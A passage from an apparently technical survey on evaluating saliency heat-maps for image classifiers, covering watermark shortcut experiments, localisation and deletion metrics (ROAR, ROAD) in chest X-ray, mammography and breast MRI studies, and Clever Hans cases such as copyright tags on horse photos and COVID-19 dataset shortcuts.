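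The later experiments show that a result on ImageNet or handwritten digits may not hold for chest X-rays, so the test needs to be run on the detector's own images. They do not show that Guided Backpropagation is reliable in general. On the images where it failed, its maps did not distinguish a trained network from a random one, and a user cannot know in advance whether it will fail on a given set of images.

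The test is easy to pass. Random numbers generated from the weights would pass it, because changing the weights would change the numbers. So would the plain gradient, which in the lesion example is as large for the healthy tissue as for the lesion spot. Recent papers sometimes conclude more from a pass than it supports. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) runs the test on an image classifier built as a transformer rather than a convolutional network. The maps before and after randomisation had low similarity, and the paper concludes that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". Low similarity shows that the maps depend on the weights, but not that they mark the right places.

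### A watermark on the dogs

An experimenter can also decide what a network will learn, instead of removing what it has learnt. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) did this in *Feature salience* with 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. In one version of the data, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats have a translucent watermark at a fixed place near the top, which a network can use as a shortcut to tell the animals apart. In a balanced version, half of the pictures of each animal have the watermark, so it carries no information about which animal is shown. The third version has no watermarks.

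They trained convolutional networks on each version and tested every network on all three. The table gives the area under the ROC curve as a percentage. This is the chance that a randomly chosen dog gets a higher score for "dog" than a randomly chosen cat, so guessing would give 50.

| Watermarks in training | Tested with shortcut | Tested with balanced watermarks | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
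| Mostly on dogs | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| On half of each | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| None | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

The networks in the first row had clearly learnt the shortcut, since their result fell by more than 13 points when the watermark stopped being informative. They did better on pictures without a watermark than on the balanced ones, probably because a missing watermark shifts every picture's score towards "cat" by a similar amount and mostly preserves their ranking.

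If heat-maps show what a network relies on, the watermark should stand out much more in the maps of these networks than in those of the other networks. Clark and colleagues made two copies of each test picture, one with the watermark and one without, and compared the average value in the watermark's area with the average over the whole map. They used five methods: Integrated Gradients, two forms of relevance propagation, a gradient-based version of SHAP, and deconvolution, which is related to Guided Backpropagation.

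For all five, the maps highlighted the watermark whenever it was in the picture, whatever the network had learnt. Its presence in the test picture explained more than 45% of the variation in the measure, while whether it had been informative during training explained at most 3%. Even the maps of networks trained without watermarks highlighted it. The maps looked much like the output of an edge detector.

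In an earlier finding, relevance propagation highlighted a photographer's watermark in pictures of horses, and researchers took this as a sign that the classifier relied on the watermark. It may well have, but if the map would have looked the same for a classifier that ignored the watermark, the map was not evidence either way.

Some heat on the watermark is justified even for the networks trained without watermarks, because their result fell from 89.8 to 87.1 when half of the pictures had watermarks. The networks with the shortcut lost much more, 13 points, but the maps hardly reflect this difference.

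The measure used by Clark and colleagues may have hidden part of the difference between the networks. They took absolute values and compared each region with the rest of the same map, which discarded both the direction and the overall size of the effect. The watermark should consistently raise the score for "dog" in a network with the shortcut, but there is no reason to expect a consistent direction in a network trained without watermarks. Averaging signed maps over many watermarked pictures might therefore have separated the two networks. The result is strong evidence against the unsigned maps that people usually look at, and weaker evidence against the methods themselves.

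A missing watermark was also evidence, but the maps did not show it. The watermark was on 80% of dogs and 20% of cats, so its presence multiplies the odds of "dog" by 4 and its absence divides them by 4. An ideal detector would add about 1.4 to its score when the watermark is present and subtract 1.4 when it is absent. On pictures without a watermark, the values in that corner were close to the average for the map. This is not necessarily an error, because a network can reach the same scores by adding 2.8 for a watermark and putting the −1.4 in its bias, which is not tied to any location in the picture.

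Brightness also affected the watermark's importance, which was much lower when the researchers changed the encoding so that bright areas had small numbers instead of large ones. Several of the methods multiply by the pixel's value or by its distance from a baseline, which probably explains why a pale watermark receives so much importance in the ordinary encoding. The five methods did not include Grad-CAM or plain gradient saliency. Grad-CAM works from feature maps and doesn't multiply by pixel values.

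### Known and unknown shortcuts

An auditor who already suspects the watermark hardly needs a map, because adding the watermark to pictures without one, or removing it where it is present, shows directly how much the score changes. The skin-lesion study described earlier established the role of its coloured patches this way. A map can still help the auditor choose what to test first.

The maps would be more valuable if they could reveal a shortcut that nobody had thought of. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations can do this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They planted artefacts in the training images, confirmed that the resulting models relied on them, and then assessed the explanations as if the user didn't know what the artefact was. Besides heat-maps, they tested explanations based on human concepts such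 as "striped" and explanations that list the most influential training images.

All three kinds proved ineffective when the artefact was unknown, especially when it was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Blur is particularly difficult to identify from a heat-map because it has no outline and covers much of the picture. Even a perfectly faithful map of a network that relies on blur would show a broad patch of background, and a reader would have to guess which property of that background mattered.

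Heat-maps could also indicate that a model relied on an artefact when it did not, and Clark and colleagues later found similar results for watermarks. These false alarms take more work to rule out when the shortcut is unknown. One test is enough to check a suspected watermark, but without a specific suspect, an auditor has to test every collarbone, ruler or image border that the heat-map highlights.

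*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches the more hopeful conclusion that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts. It compares explanations for models that have learnt a shortcut with those for models that have not, using a method that applies to heat-maps and other kinds of explanation.

Both conclusions can be true. A consistent difference between the two groups of maps shows that the maps contain some information about the shortcut. To use that information, however, an auditor would need to know what the maps look like for a model that hasn't learned the shortcut. Usually there is only one model, trained on the only images available. If those images contain the shortcut, a model retrained on them will learn it too.

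## Measurements on trained medical classifiers: does the map match the lesion, and does the score depend on it?

Nobody knows in advance which pixels a trained medical classifier uses, so researchers rarely have a correct map to compare a classifier's map with. They can instead test the map's localisation by comparing it with a radiologist's outline of the lesion, and its faithfulness by covering part of the image and running the classifier again. A map can pass either test and fail the other.

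A pneumothorax is a pocket of air between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often drain the air through a chest tube, so many X-rays with a pneumothorax also show a tube. Suppose that in one such X-ray, the air pocket adds 0.5 to a pneumothorax detector's presence score, the tube adds 3 and the bias is −1. The score is 2.5, and the network outputs "present".

| | Map that peaks on the tube | Map that peaks on the air pocket |
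|---|---|---|
| Does the peak lie on the lesion? | No | Yes |
| Score after covering the peak | −0.5 ("absent") | 2.0 ("present") |

The map that peaks on the tube fails the localisation test because it correctly shows what the network relies on. The other map would reassure a radiologist, although the network hardly uses the air pocket. In a patient who has not yet had a tube, the same air pocket would give a score of −0.5, and the network would miss it.

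*Per-Lesion Mask-Supervised Attention for Multi-Label Diabetic Retinopathy Lesion Detection*, a recent paper on retinal damage from diabetes, tests separately whether its maps highlight the lesions and whether the prediction depends on the highlighted regions. It also tests whether the highlighting stays within the retina.

### Hits, overlap and chance

The simplest measure of localisation is the pointing game, which counts a hit if the highest point of the map lies inside the lesion's outline or within a small margin around it. The score for a set of images is the percentage of hits. The measure ignores the rest of the map, so a map that peaks on the lesion counts as a hit even if it also has high values across the background.

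Overlap measures use more of the map. A program first marks every pixel above some threshold as hot. If $H$ is the hot region and $L$ the region inside the outline, the intersection over union is

$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{|H\cap L|}{|H\cup L|},$$

which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if the two regions don't touch. This measure is hard on small lesions. A hot region that extends 10 pixels too far on every side of a lesion of 80 by 80 pixels has an overlap of 0.64. With the same margin around a lesion of 20 by 20 pixels, the overlap is 0.25.

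The area under the precision-recall curve avoids the need to choose a threshold. Precision is the share of hot pixels that lie on the lesion, and recall is the share of the lesion that is hot. The area summarises both across all possible thresholds in one number between 0 and 1.

These numbers are hard to interpret without their chance levels, the values that an uninformative map would reach. A peak placed at random hits a lesion that covers 1% of the image 1% of the time, but it hits an enlarged heart that covers a quarter of the image 25% of the time. The area under the precision-recall curve also has a chance level equal to the lesion's share of the pixels. The retinopathy paper uses a measure whose chance level is 0.5 for lesions of any size, and it excludes the black border around the retina, whose pixels would be easy negatives.

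Random placement is also an easy baseline to beat, because many diseases occur more often in certain parts of the body. A map that marks the usual location in every patient can score well above chance without using the patient's image or the network.

### Chest X-rays against an average outline

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, included a map of this kind in their comparison. They trained yes-or-no classifiers on two public collections of chest X-rays, one for pneumothorax (10,675 images) and one for pneumonia (14,863). The test sets contained 246 and 601 positive cases. For each disease, they averaged the outlines or boxes that radiologists had drawn on images outside the test set, and used this average as the map for every test image.

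The eight methods tested included gradient saliency, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM. Two networks trained on the radiologists' markings, a U-Net for pneumothorax and a RetinaNet for pneumonia, served as the upper benchmark. The table gives the mean area under the precision-recall curve.

| | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst method (smoothed Integrated Gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
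| Average of the radiologists' markings | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained on the markings | 0.404 | 0.596 |

Only XRAI, which builds whole regions from Integrated Gradients, was significantly better than the average marking. Grad-CAM did not differ significantly from the average for pneumothorax and did worse for pneumonia. When Arun and colleagues replaced all the network's weights with random ones, XRAI's maps still resembled the originals more than the maps of two different patients resembled each other. Some of XRAI's success may therefore come from following shapes in the image.

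The comparison with the U-Net and the RetinaNet supports Arun and colleagues' practical advice to train a network on outlines if the goal is to locate disease. It is weaker evidence on whether the maps explain the classifier. A classifier trained only on labels may use other evidence, such as a chest tube, which Arun and colleagues give as an example because much of the tube lies outside the outlined air pocket. Another example is low lung volume, which suggests that the patient is in hospital and has no specific location in the image.

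Arun and colleagues also trained the same architecture twice and compared the maps. For pneumothorax, the structural similarity between the two sets ranged from 0.176 for SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient maps of noisy copies of the image, to 0.643 for XRAI. For two U-Nets, it was 0.976. Maps that change after retraining aren't necessarily wrong, because two classifiers can reach similar accuracy with different evidence, and then faithful maps ought to differ. They accept that the maps need not agree, though they consider agreement desirable.

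### Chest X-rays against radiologists

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022) compared seven heat-map methods with radiologists. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of findings on 668 chest X-rays, and three others independently marked the same findings. The second group's agreement with the first served as the human benchmark. Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods, but all of them did significantly worse than the radiologists. Averaged over the ten findings, Grad-CAM's overlap was 24% lower than the human benchmark and its hit rate was 29% lower.

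The averages combine conditions with very different results. Grad-CAM's overlap was 76% lower than the radiologists' for lung lesions, which are often small, but more than twice as high as theirs for consolidation. The radiologists' highest overlap was 0.72, for enlarged hearts, so a perfect score is not a realistic standard for the maps.

A classifier can detect a finding accurately even when its maps locate it poorly, as with support devices such as tubes and pacemakers. The area under the ROC curve for detecting these devices was 0.969, but the peak of the Grad-CAM map fell on a device only 35.5% of the time. Many of these devices are long and thin, and the Grad-CAM grid had only 14 by 14 cells for images about 2,000 pixels wide.

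Grad-CAM did worse on small findings and on elongated or irregular ones. In a regression, overlap rose by 0.57 from the smallest to the largest examples of a finding and fell by 0.43 from the least to the most elongated. Part of the size effect comes from how overlap is calculated, since the same error in position lowers overlap more for a small finding. A larger finding is also easier to hit by chance. But the radiologists' overlap is calculated the same way, and Grad-CAM was furthest behind them on small and complex findings, so the calculation can't explain the whole effect.

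The maps also tended to match the outlines better when the network was more confident. The overlap analysis built in some of this relationship by replacing the map with a blank one whenever the predicted probability was below a threshold. When the researchers counted hits only for findings that were actually present, higher confidence went with better localisation for four of the ten.

The outlines have become a benchmark for newer designs. *MedicalPatchNet* uses them to compare the maps from its patch-by-patch chest X-ray classifier with Grad-CAM's, again by hit rate and overlap.

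### Mammograms of dense breasts

Comparisons between groups of patients need more care, because the groups may have different lesions. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (Jaheen, 2026) addresses this problem in mammography. Dense breast tissue can hide cancers because it looks white on a mammogram, as many cancers do. If heat-maps are also worse in dense breasts, the patients whose images are hardest to read get the least reliable maps.

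The audit covers 1,345 mammogram views from 751 patients. Every view contains a malignant lesion, and 632 show dense breasts. Jaheen trained three convolutional architectures, ResNet-50, EfficientNet-B3 and ConvNeXt-T, each with a single output for malignancy. Under five-fold cross-validation, each map came from a classifier that had not been trained on that patient's images. Jaheen computed the maps with Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and occlusion, blurring a window 12.5 mm wide for occlusion, and scored only the maps' positive values.

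A map's peak counted as a hit if it was within 5 mm of the lesion. Grad-CAM's peaks hit 44% of the lesions in dense breasts and 58% of those in other breasts. Chance hits don't explain the difference, because the dense breasts were smaller and a random peak would have hit slightly more often in them.

The second measure, energy lift, takes the whole map into account and corrects for lesion size. If the lesion has area $|M|$ and receives a share $E$ of the heat in a breast of area $|B|$, the measure is essentially

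$$\lambda=\log_2\frac{E/|M|}{(1-E)/(|B|-|M|)} .$$

This compares the heat per pixel on the lesion with the heat per pixel elsewhere in the breast. A uniform map scores 0 for any lesion, and each additional bit doubles the ratio. A lesion that covers 2% of the breast and gets 4% of the heat scores about 1 bit. (Jaheen mixes a little uniform heat into each map so that the value stays finite when the lesion gets none.)

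The table shows the difference in map quality between dense and other breasts, before and after adjusting for the kinds of cases in each group. Negative numbers mean worse maps in dense breasts.

| Method | Hits per 100 cancers, unadjusted | Hits per 100 cancers, adjusted | Energy lift in bits, unadjusted | Energy lift in bits, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | −14.1 | −7.6 | −0.86 | −0.15 |
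| Integrated Gradients | −10.4 | −3.7 | −0.62 | +0.10 |
| Occlusion | −12.7 | −6.8 | −1.27 | −0.56 |

Lesion type accounts for most of what the adjustment removes. Calcifications, which are clusters of tiny calcium specks, appeared in 58.7% of malignant views of dense breasts and 31.8% of malignant views of other breasts. Masses, or solid lumps, were correspondingly rarer in dense breasts. Maps scored 1.81 bits lower on calcifications than on masses, so the difference of 27 percentage points in frequency would by itself produce a gap of about half a bit between dense and other breasts.

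The adjusted gap for occlusion was statistically significant, but it is not a strong result. The gap was −1.19 bits for EfficientNet but only −0.07 for ResNet-50. The main analysis also assumed that lesion type and the other case factors affect all three methods equally, and a test gave clear evidence against this assumption. Without it, the gaps were about −0.2 bits for every method, and none was significant. The adjusted differences in hits were also not significant after Jaheen corrected for the number of tests.

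Whether the adjustment is fair depends on why dense breasts have more calcifications in this collection. Dense tissue may hide masses, so radiologists find fewer of them. If so, density partly causes the difference in lesion type, and adjusting for lesion type removes some of the effect the audit set out to measure. Jaheen therefore made a separate adjustment only for factors that density could not have caused, such as breast size and the direction of the view. Grad-CAM's gap was then −0.51 bits, about two thirds of the unadjusted gap. The distinction matters little for the patient, because the unadjusted figures describe the maps that she and her doctor would see.

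### Was the map wrong, or the classifier?

Jaheen added three controls that help to tell a poor map from a classifier that wasn't using the cancer.

One control was a map made without a classifier, which marks small spots that stand out from their surroundings. It scored 0.44 bits lower in dense breasts, so lesions there are less conspicuous. All three methods had larger unadjusted density gaps, but after correction for multiple tests the excess was significant only for occlusion. Another control replaced the learnt weights with random ones. The density gap then disappeared, so it depends on something the networks had learnt.

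The third control directly tests how much the classifier relies on the lesion. Jaheen filled in the lesion and the 5 mm around it using the surrounding tissue, then recorded the drop in the score. Filling in any part of a mammogram could disturb the classifier, so to isolate the effect of losing the lesion, Jaheen did the same to up to five regions of the same shape elsewhere in the breast and subtracted their average drop.

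By this measure, the classifiers relied less on lesions in dense breasts, both before and after adjustment. They were also less accurate in dense breasts, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.755 against 0.820. Maps that show less heat on lesions in dense breasts are therefore at least partly correct, and a better heat-map method would not completely eliminate the difference in heat. The adjusted difference in reliance came from an exploratory analysis, and its interval only just excluded zero, so the analysis needs repeating.

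All the images come from one collection of digitised film, so modern digital mammograms may give different results. Every view contains a lesion that a radiologist had found, so the classifiers learnt to distinguish malignant lesions from benign ones rather than to detect whether a breast contains any lesion. The collection also lacks cancers that dense tissue hid completely, which are the ones that matter most to a woman with dense breasts.

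### Heat inside the lungs of men and women

Haupt, Jolkver and Schwerk (2026), in *Explainable AI for chest radiographs*, compared the maps of men and women by a looser standard of localisation, measuring how much of each map's heat lay inside the lungs. They trained the Inception v3 network five times to detect pneumonia and averaged the five Grad-CAM maps of each X-ray. Their test set had 1,000 images, with equal numbers of men and women and of positive and negative cases.

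The share was 64.7% for men and 60.8% for women. In false positives it was lower, at 48.9% for men and 42.0% for women. Among 250 healthy patients of each sex, there were 73 false positives for women and 55 for men. Haupt and colleagues suggest that breast shadows or other soft tissue outside the lungs may have influenced the network, but they did not test this and treat the difference only as a hint for further study.

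The hint is weaker than it looks because the measure is not compared with a chance level. In a uniform map, the share of heat inside the lungs would equal the share of the image that the lungs fill. If women's lungs fill slightly less of the image, a difference of four percentage points could arise without any difference in what the network uses. The lungs are also a very large target, so heat in the healthy left lung of a patient with pneumonia in the right lung counts as correct. The data included boxes around the pneumonia that would have shown this mistake.

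Each published example map explains the answer the network gave, whether yes or no. If the measurements used the same kind of map, the overall percentages mix evidence for pneumonia in some patients with evidence against it in others. In a patient classified as healthy, heat inside the lungs would mean that the network used those areas as evidence against pneumonia. Haupt and colleagues also report the four outcomes separately, which limits the mixing. The share inside the lungs was highest for correctly classified healthy patients, at 71.5% for men and 68.1% for women.

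### Deleting and inserting pixels

The outlines don't show whether the score depends on the regions the map highlights. The usual test for this is a deletion curve. As in the earlier test of signed saliency maps, a program removes pixels or patches a few at a time, starting with the highest values in the map, and records the network's confidence in its original answer after each step. A smaller area under the curve is better. An insertion curve starts from an empty image and restores the highest-ranked parts first, so a larger area is better.

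The program has to replace pixels rather than remove them, since a convolutional network needs a value at every position, and a photograph full of grey dots is unlike anything in the training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a new network trained on photographs with the same damage reached 63.53%. So most of the information needed for the task was still in the pictures, and the original network failed largely because it had not been trained on such pictures.

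Their remedy, called RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), makes retraining part of the test:

1. Compute a heat-map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-ranked pixels, from 10% to 90% of them, with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered training images, five for each setting.
4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test images. The further it falls, the better the map has found the informative pixels.

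On three large collections of photographs, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better than a random ranking. Only two ways of combining maps from several noisy copies of an image did clearly better.

ROAR tests the information in the images more than the network that made the maps. In the pneumothorax example, the map that peaks on the tube is faithful. But if the program removes every tube, a new network can learn to detect the air pocket instead, and its accuracy may hardly fall. The map would then score poorly on ROAR even though it had correctly shown the shortcut. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that retraining produces a different network and that accuracy may drop only when all redundant features are gone, which is one reason they remove many different proportions of the pixels.

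### What the shape of the hole gives away

In detection tasks, ROAR can also underrate a good map. Suppose the map covers the lesion in every positive image and highlights small, scattered areas in every negative one. Removing the highlighted pixels leaves one compact grey hole in each positive image and many small holes in each negative one. A new network can then classify the images by their holes, even though the lesions are gone, and ROAR will score the map as if it had missed the evidence.

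Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, describe this leak in terms of mutual information, which measures how much one thing tells us about another. Write $C$ for the label, $M$ for the shape of the removed region and $x'$ for the altered image. Then

$$I(x';C)=I(x';C\mid M)+I(M;C)-I(M;C\mid x').$$

The left-hand side is what a new network can learn about the label from the altered images. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which the test is supposed to measure. The second is the information in the shape of the hole. The third cancels the second if the altered image doesn't reveal where the hole is. When the hole is filled with uniform grey, its location is obvious, so the third term is close to zero and the hole's shape still leaks information about the label.

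The leak can be large. Rong and colleagues trained a network only on the shapes of the regions removed from CIFAR-10's tiny photographs. It identified the correct class out of ten up to almost 80% of the time, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

Their own test, RemOve And Debias (ROAD), hides the missing pixels by setting each one to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, the program solves the equations for all of them together. It then adds a little noise so that a network can't recognise the filled areas by their smoothness.

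This made the results more consistent. A good map should do well whether its highest-ranked or lowest-ranked pixels are removed first. The rankings of eight methods from these two tests had a correlation of −0.01 with a uniform filling and 0.61 with the new one. The rankings also stayed much the same without retraining, with a correlation of 0.84 when the highest-ranked pixels were removed first and 0.94 in the reverse order. ROAD therefore skips the retraining, which cuts the time for one method from over an hour to about half a minute.

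The shape of the map still affects the result. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) blurred existing heat-maps or enlarged their bright spots. Neither operation adds information about the network, yet in most comparisons both improved the maps' ROAD results. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had found a similar effect with ROAR. Grad-CAM did slightly better than the paper's own, more detailed method, but not once the detailed maps were smoothed as well. Neighbouring pixels carry much the same information, so removing scattered pixels leaves most of it in the image, while removing a solid patch takes it away. Grad-CAM's coarse grid therefore gives it an advantage in these tests that is unrelated to how well it describes the network.

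Jaheen applied ROAD to the mammography classifiers, replacing between 1% and 20% of the breast. In 94% to 99% of the views, replacing the hottest pixels first lowered the score more than replacing the coldest first. The same study also found that Grad-CAM's peaks missed more than half of the cancers in dense breasts. So a map can do better than chance at marking what the score depends on and still fail to point to the cancer. The ROAD result is modest, though, because a map passes if its hottest pixels affect the score more than its coldest, and a simple map of bright tissue might pass too.

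### The choice of filling in breast MRI

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, show how much a deletion result can depend on what replaces the deleted parts of the image. They studied a classifier that sorts breast MRI scans into those with no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. It is a transformer, a type of network that divides the image into patches and calculates how much each patch should draw on the others. The dataset had 1,022 scans, 116 of them for testing, and the classifier got 57% of the test scans right.

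They deleted patches in four ways: replacing them with a black value far below anything in the scans, replacing them with a white value far above, replacing them with the scan's lowest value, and attention masking, which makes the transformer ignore the patch. The table gives the area under the deletion curve, averaged over the three classes; lower is better.

| Replacement | Random order | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
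|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.358 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.383 |
| Lowest value in the scan | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.388 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.417 |

Grad-CAM is barely distinguishable from a random order with black patches, but far better than one with patches set to the lowest value in the scan. Grad-CAM's own result hardly changes between the rows, but the result for random deletion does, because a few extreme patches anywhere in the scan are enough to disrupt the classifier. Grad-CAM's maps would seem nearly worthless for this classifier if they were evaluated only with black patches, and quite good if they were evaluated only with attention masking. Poolpol and colleagues prefer attention masking because it doesn't introduce artificial values.

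HiResCAM does worse than Grad-CAM in every row, and with black patches it is no better than a random order. The proof that HiResCAM is faithful in certain networks doesn't cover transformers, so these results don't contradict it. Tests of this kind may favour diffuse maps, and Grad-CAM's map was the more diffuse one in the malignant example that Poolpol and colleagues show.

These figures can't be carried over to a convolutional detector with one output, which has no attention to mask. But Rong and colleagues found that in convolutional networks, too, changing the filling changed which methods ranked highest.

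### When the image is already "absent"

Deletion has a further weakness in yes-or-no detection. An image with everything removed belongs to none of the classes in a thousand-class network, but for a tumour detector it is often a valid example of "absent". In that case, regardless of the order of removal, the curve for a positive image ends at "absent", and the curve for a negative image starts and ends there.

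The simple tumour detector from the section on absence has four cells, and its score is −1 for a healthy scan and 1 for a scan with a tumour in one cell. If we delete the tumour cell first, the probability of "present" drops from 0.73 to 0.27 and stays there, so it averages 0.36 over the five points of the curve. If we delete the tumour cell last, the average is 0.64, and a random order gives 0.50 on average. The test therefore distinguishes a good map from a bad one.

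On the healthy scan, the score starts at −1 and stays there after every deletion, so all maps get the same result, including a random one. An insertion curve fails in the same way, because the empty image it starts from is already classified as "absent".

The other detector in that section responds differently because it has a channel for healthy tissue. A black patch does not count as healthy tissue, so each one raises the score by 2, and the first is enough to change the answer to "present". The order of deletion still makes no difference, since every cell of healthy tissue counts equally. Whether an empty image scores as healthy depends on both the network and the filling, so anyone who runs a deletion test should report the score of a completely filled image alongside the curves.

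Averaging over classes can hide the problem. Suppose a two-output detector gives every heavily blackened scan a probability of 0.9 for "absent". Confidence in the right answer is then 0.9 for negative scans and 0.1 for positive ones, which averages to 0.5 for any map. With three classes the average is one third, whichever class the network scores highest for blackened scans. The results for black patches in the breast MRI study, between 0.346 and 0.358 for all methods, are only slightly above that. A detector's deletion results should therefore be reported separately for images called "present" and images called "absent".

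Lesion outlines also can't be used to check maps of negative images, because those images contain no lesion. The available tests depend on whether the detector's answer is a true positive, false positive, true negative or false negative.

| Outcome | Is there a lesion to outline? | Can the probability of "present" fall much? |
|---|---|---|
| True positive | Yes | Yes |
| False positive | No | Yes |
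| False negative | Yes | No |
| True negative | No | No |

Deletion can be most useful for false positives. If covering a rib or the edge of the image changes the answer to "absent", and covering other regions of the same size does not, the covered region probably caused the false alarm.

False negatives are easier to test with the score than with the probability. Suppose a detector misses a lesion with a score of −1, and covering the lesion lowers the score to −3. The probability only falls from 0.27 to 0.05, and the answer is "absent" both times. But the score falls by 2, as much as it would in a clear positive case, so the network did respond to the lesion and something else outweighed it.

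For true negatives, an experimenter can still use the pasting test described earlier, which adds a tumour instead of removing something.

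## Case reports: attributes, groups and shortcuts

Investigators often use heat-maps to find out what a trained classifier has learnt. They look for heat on something that should not affect the answer and guess what the classifier found there. Editing the image or retraining on different data can then show whether the guess was right. The published cases differ a lot in how well the guess was tested.

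Researchers use the name *Clever Hans* for classifiers that get the right answers from the wrong cues, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans had actually learnt to read his questioners' facial expressions and could not answer when he couldn't see a face. Hiding the face worked like an occlusion test because it removed the cue he relied on.

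### The copyright tag on the horses

One of the clearest modern cases also involves horses. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on Pascal VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs with labels for 20 kinds of object. One was a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that is not a neural network. It describes small edge patterns across the image, summarises them for the whole image and for seven parts of it, and gives the summary to a separate yes-or-no classifier for each kind of object.

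The network and the older Fisher vector classifier were almost equally good at finding horses, with average precisions of 81.6% and 80.5%. Averaged over all 20 kinds of object, the network was 12 points ahead, so the Fisher vector classifier's score on horses was suspiciously high.

Lapuschkin and colleagues made the heat-maps with layer-wise relevance propagation. In one picture of a horse and rider, the Fisher vector classifier's heat was mostly on a copyright tag in the lower left corner, while the network's heat was on the horse and rider. They searched the collection and found similar tags on about 20% of the horse pictures. Researchers had used these pictures as a benchmark for almost a decade without noticing the tags.

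Editing the pictures confirmed this interpretation. Removing the copyright tag stopped the Fisher vector classifier from recognising the horse but hardly changed the convolutional network's output. Adding the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow made the Fisher vector classifier label the picture "horse". Only the Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag, so the case is not evidence that convolutional networks rely on copyright tags.

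The edits show directly how the output changes, without relying on any map. This matters because later work with planted watermarks cast doubt on such maps, which highlighted a watermark whether or not the network had learnt to use it. Here the network's map did not highlight the tag, but the two classifiers needed different propagation rules, so their maps are not strictly comparable.

The tag also can't fully explain the result, since four fifths of the horse pictures lack one. Many of those come from riding competitions, and the Fisher vector classifier also used the hurdles. For boats it relied on water at the bottom of the picture, and it classified a shipwreck on dry land as an aeroplane. Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest two reasons why the network did better. The older classifier has separate inputs for each part of the picture, which makes it easy to give weight to one corner, and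 the network had already been trained on ImageNet pictures of zebras and sorrel horses.

But the network had its own shortcut. It needed square pictures, so a program padded rectangular ones by repeating their border pixels. In aeroplane pictures, this usually produced strips of plain blue, which the network learned to treat as evidence of an aeroplane. Changing the type of padding strongly affected its output. The researchers had missed the shortcut when they looked through heat-maps for all 20 kinds of object. They found it only with a program that computes the heat-maps for a whole class, groups similar ones and shows the groups to a person.

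### Doctors, nurses and faces

Heat on a copyright tag is an obvious warning because the tag has nothing to do with horses, but heat on a person's face is harder to interpret. Selvaraju and colleagues fine-tuned a VGG-16 network, pretrained on ImageNet, to tell doctors from nurses, using the top 250 image-search results for each. The network did well on other pictures from the search engine but got only 82% right in a later test.

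The Grad-CAM maps highlighted the face and hair, and Selvaraju and colleagues concluded that the network had learnt a gender stereotype. Its mistakes were consistent with this, as it had classified several female doctors as nurses and several male nurses as doctors. They then counted the training pictures and found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women.

To fix this, they added female doctors and male nurses, kept the number of pictures per class the same, and retrained the network. The retrained network got 90% right on a more balanced test set. In the examples they show, the highlighted regions had moved to the white coat and stethoscope for doctors and to the short sleeves for a nurse.

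This is good evidence that the training pictures were part of the problem, but weaker evidence about how much the first network relied on gender. It is unclear from the description whether the 82% and the 90% come from the same test pictures. If they don't, some of the improvement could come from an easier test.

The 82% accuracy also limits how much the network can have relied on the stereotype. A classifier that used only gender would get 85.5% of the original training pictures right, but only 50% of a test set with equal numbers of men and women in each profession. If the 82% comes from such a set, the network must have got at least 64% of the female doctors and male nurses right, even if it made no mistakes on the others, so it would have used a good deal besides gender.

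The map could not show that gender was what mattered about the face, because a face also shows age, expression and whether someone is wearing a surgical cap. The link to gender came from the pattern of mistakes and from the count. The count did not require a heat-map, but the map gave a reason to do it. A more direct test would have been to cover the faces, or to swap them between a man and a woman in the same uniform, and record the change in the score.

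### COVID-19 and the letters on the X-ray

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 accurately in chest X-rays. Most hospitals had few X-rays of COVID-19 patients, so developers tended to take positive cases from one source and negative cases from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt a typical network to see what it had learnt.

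Their first dataset had 408 positive X-rays, which others had collected from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 negative ones from a single American hospital, so every difference between the sources, from the scanner to the lettering, separated positive from negative perfectly. Janizek explained in a news article from the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that a system can then learn to tell the datasets apart without learning anything about the disease. A second dataset, with 1,596 positive and 96,270 negative X-rays, came from one region of Spain and seemed better matched.

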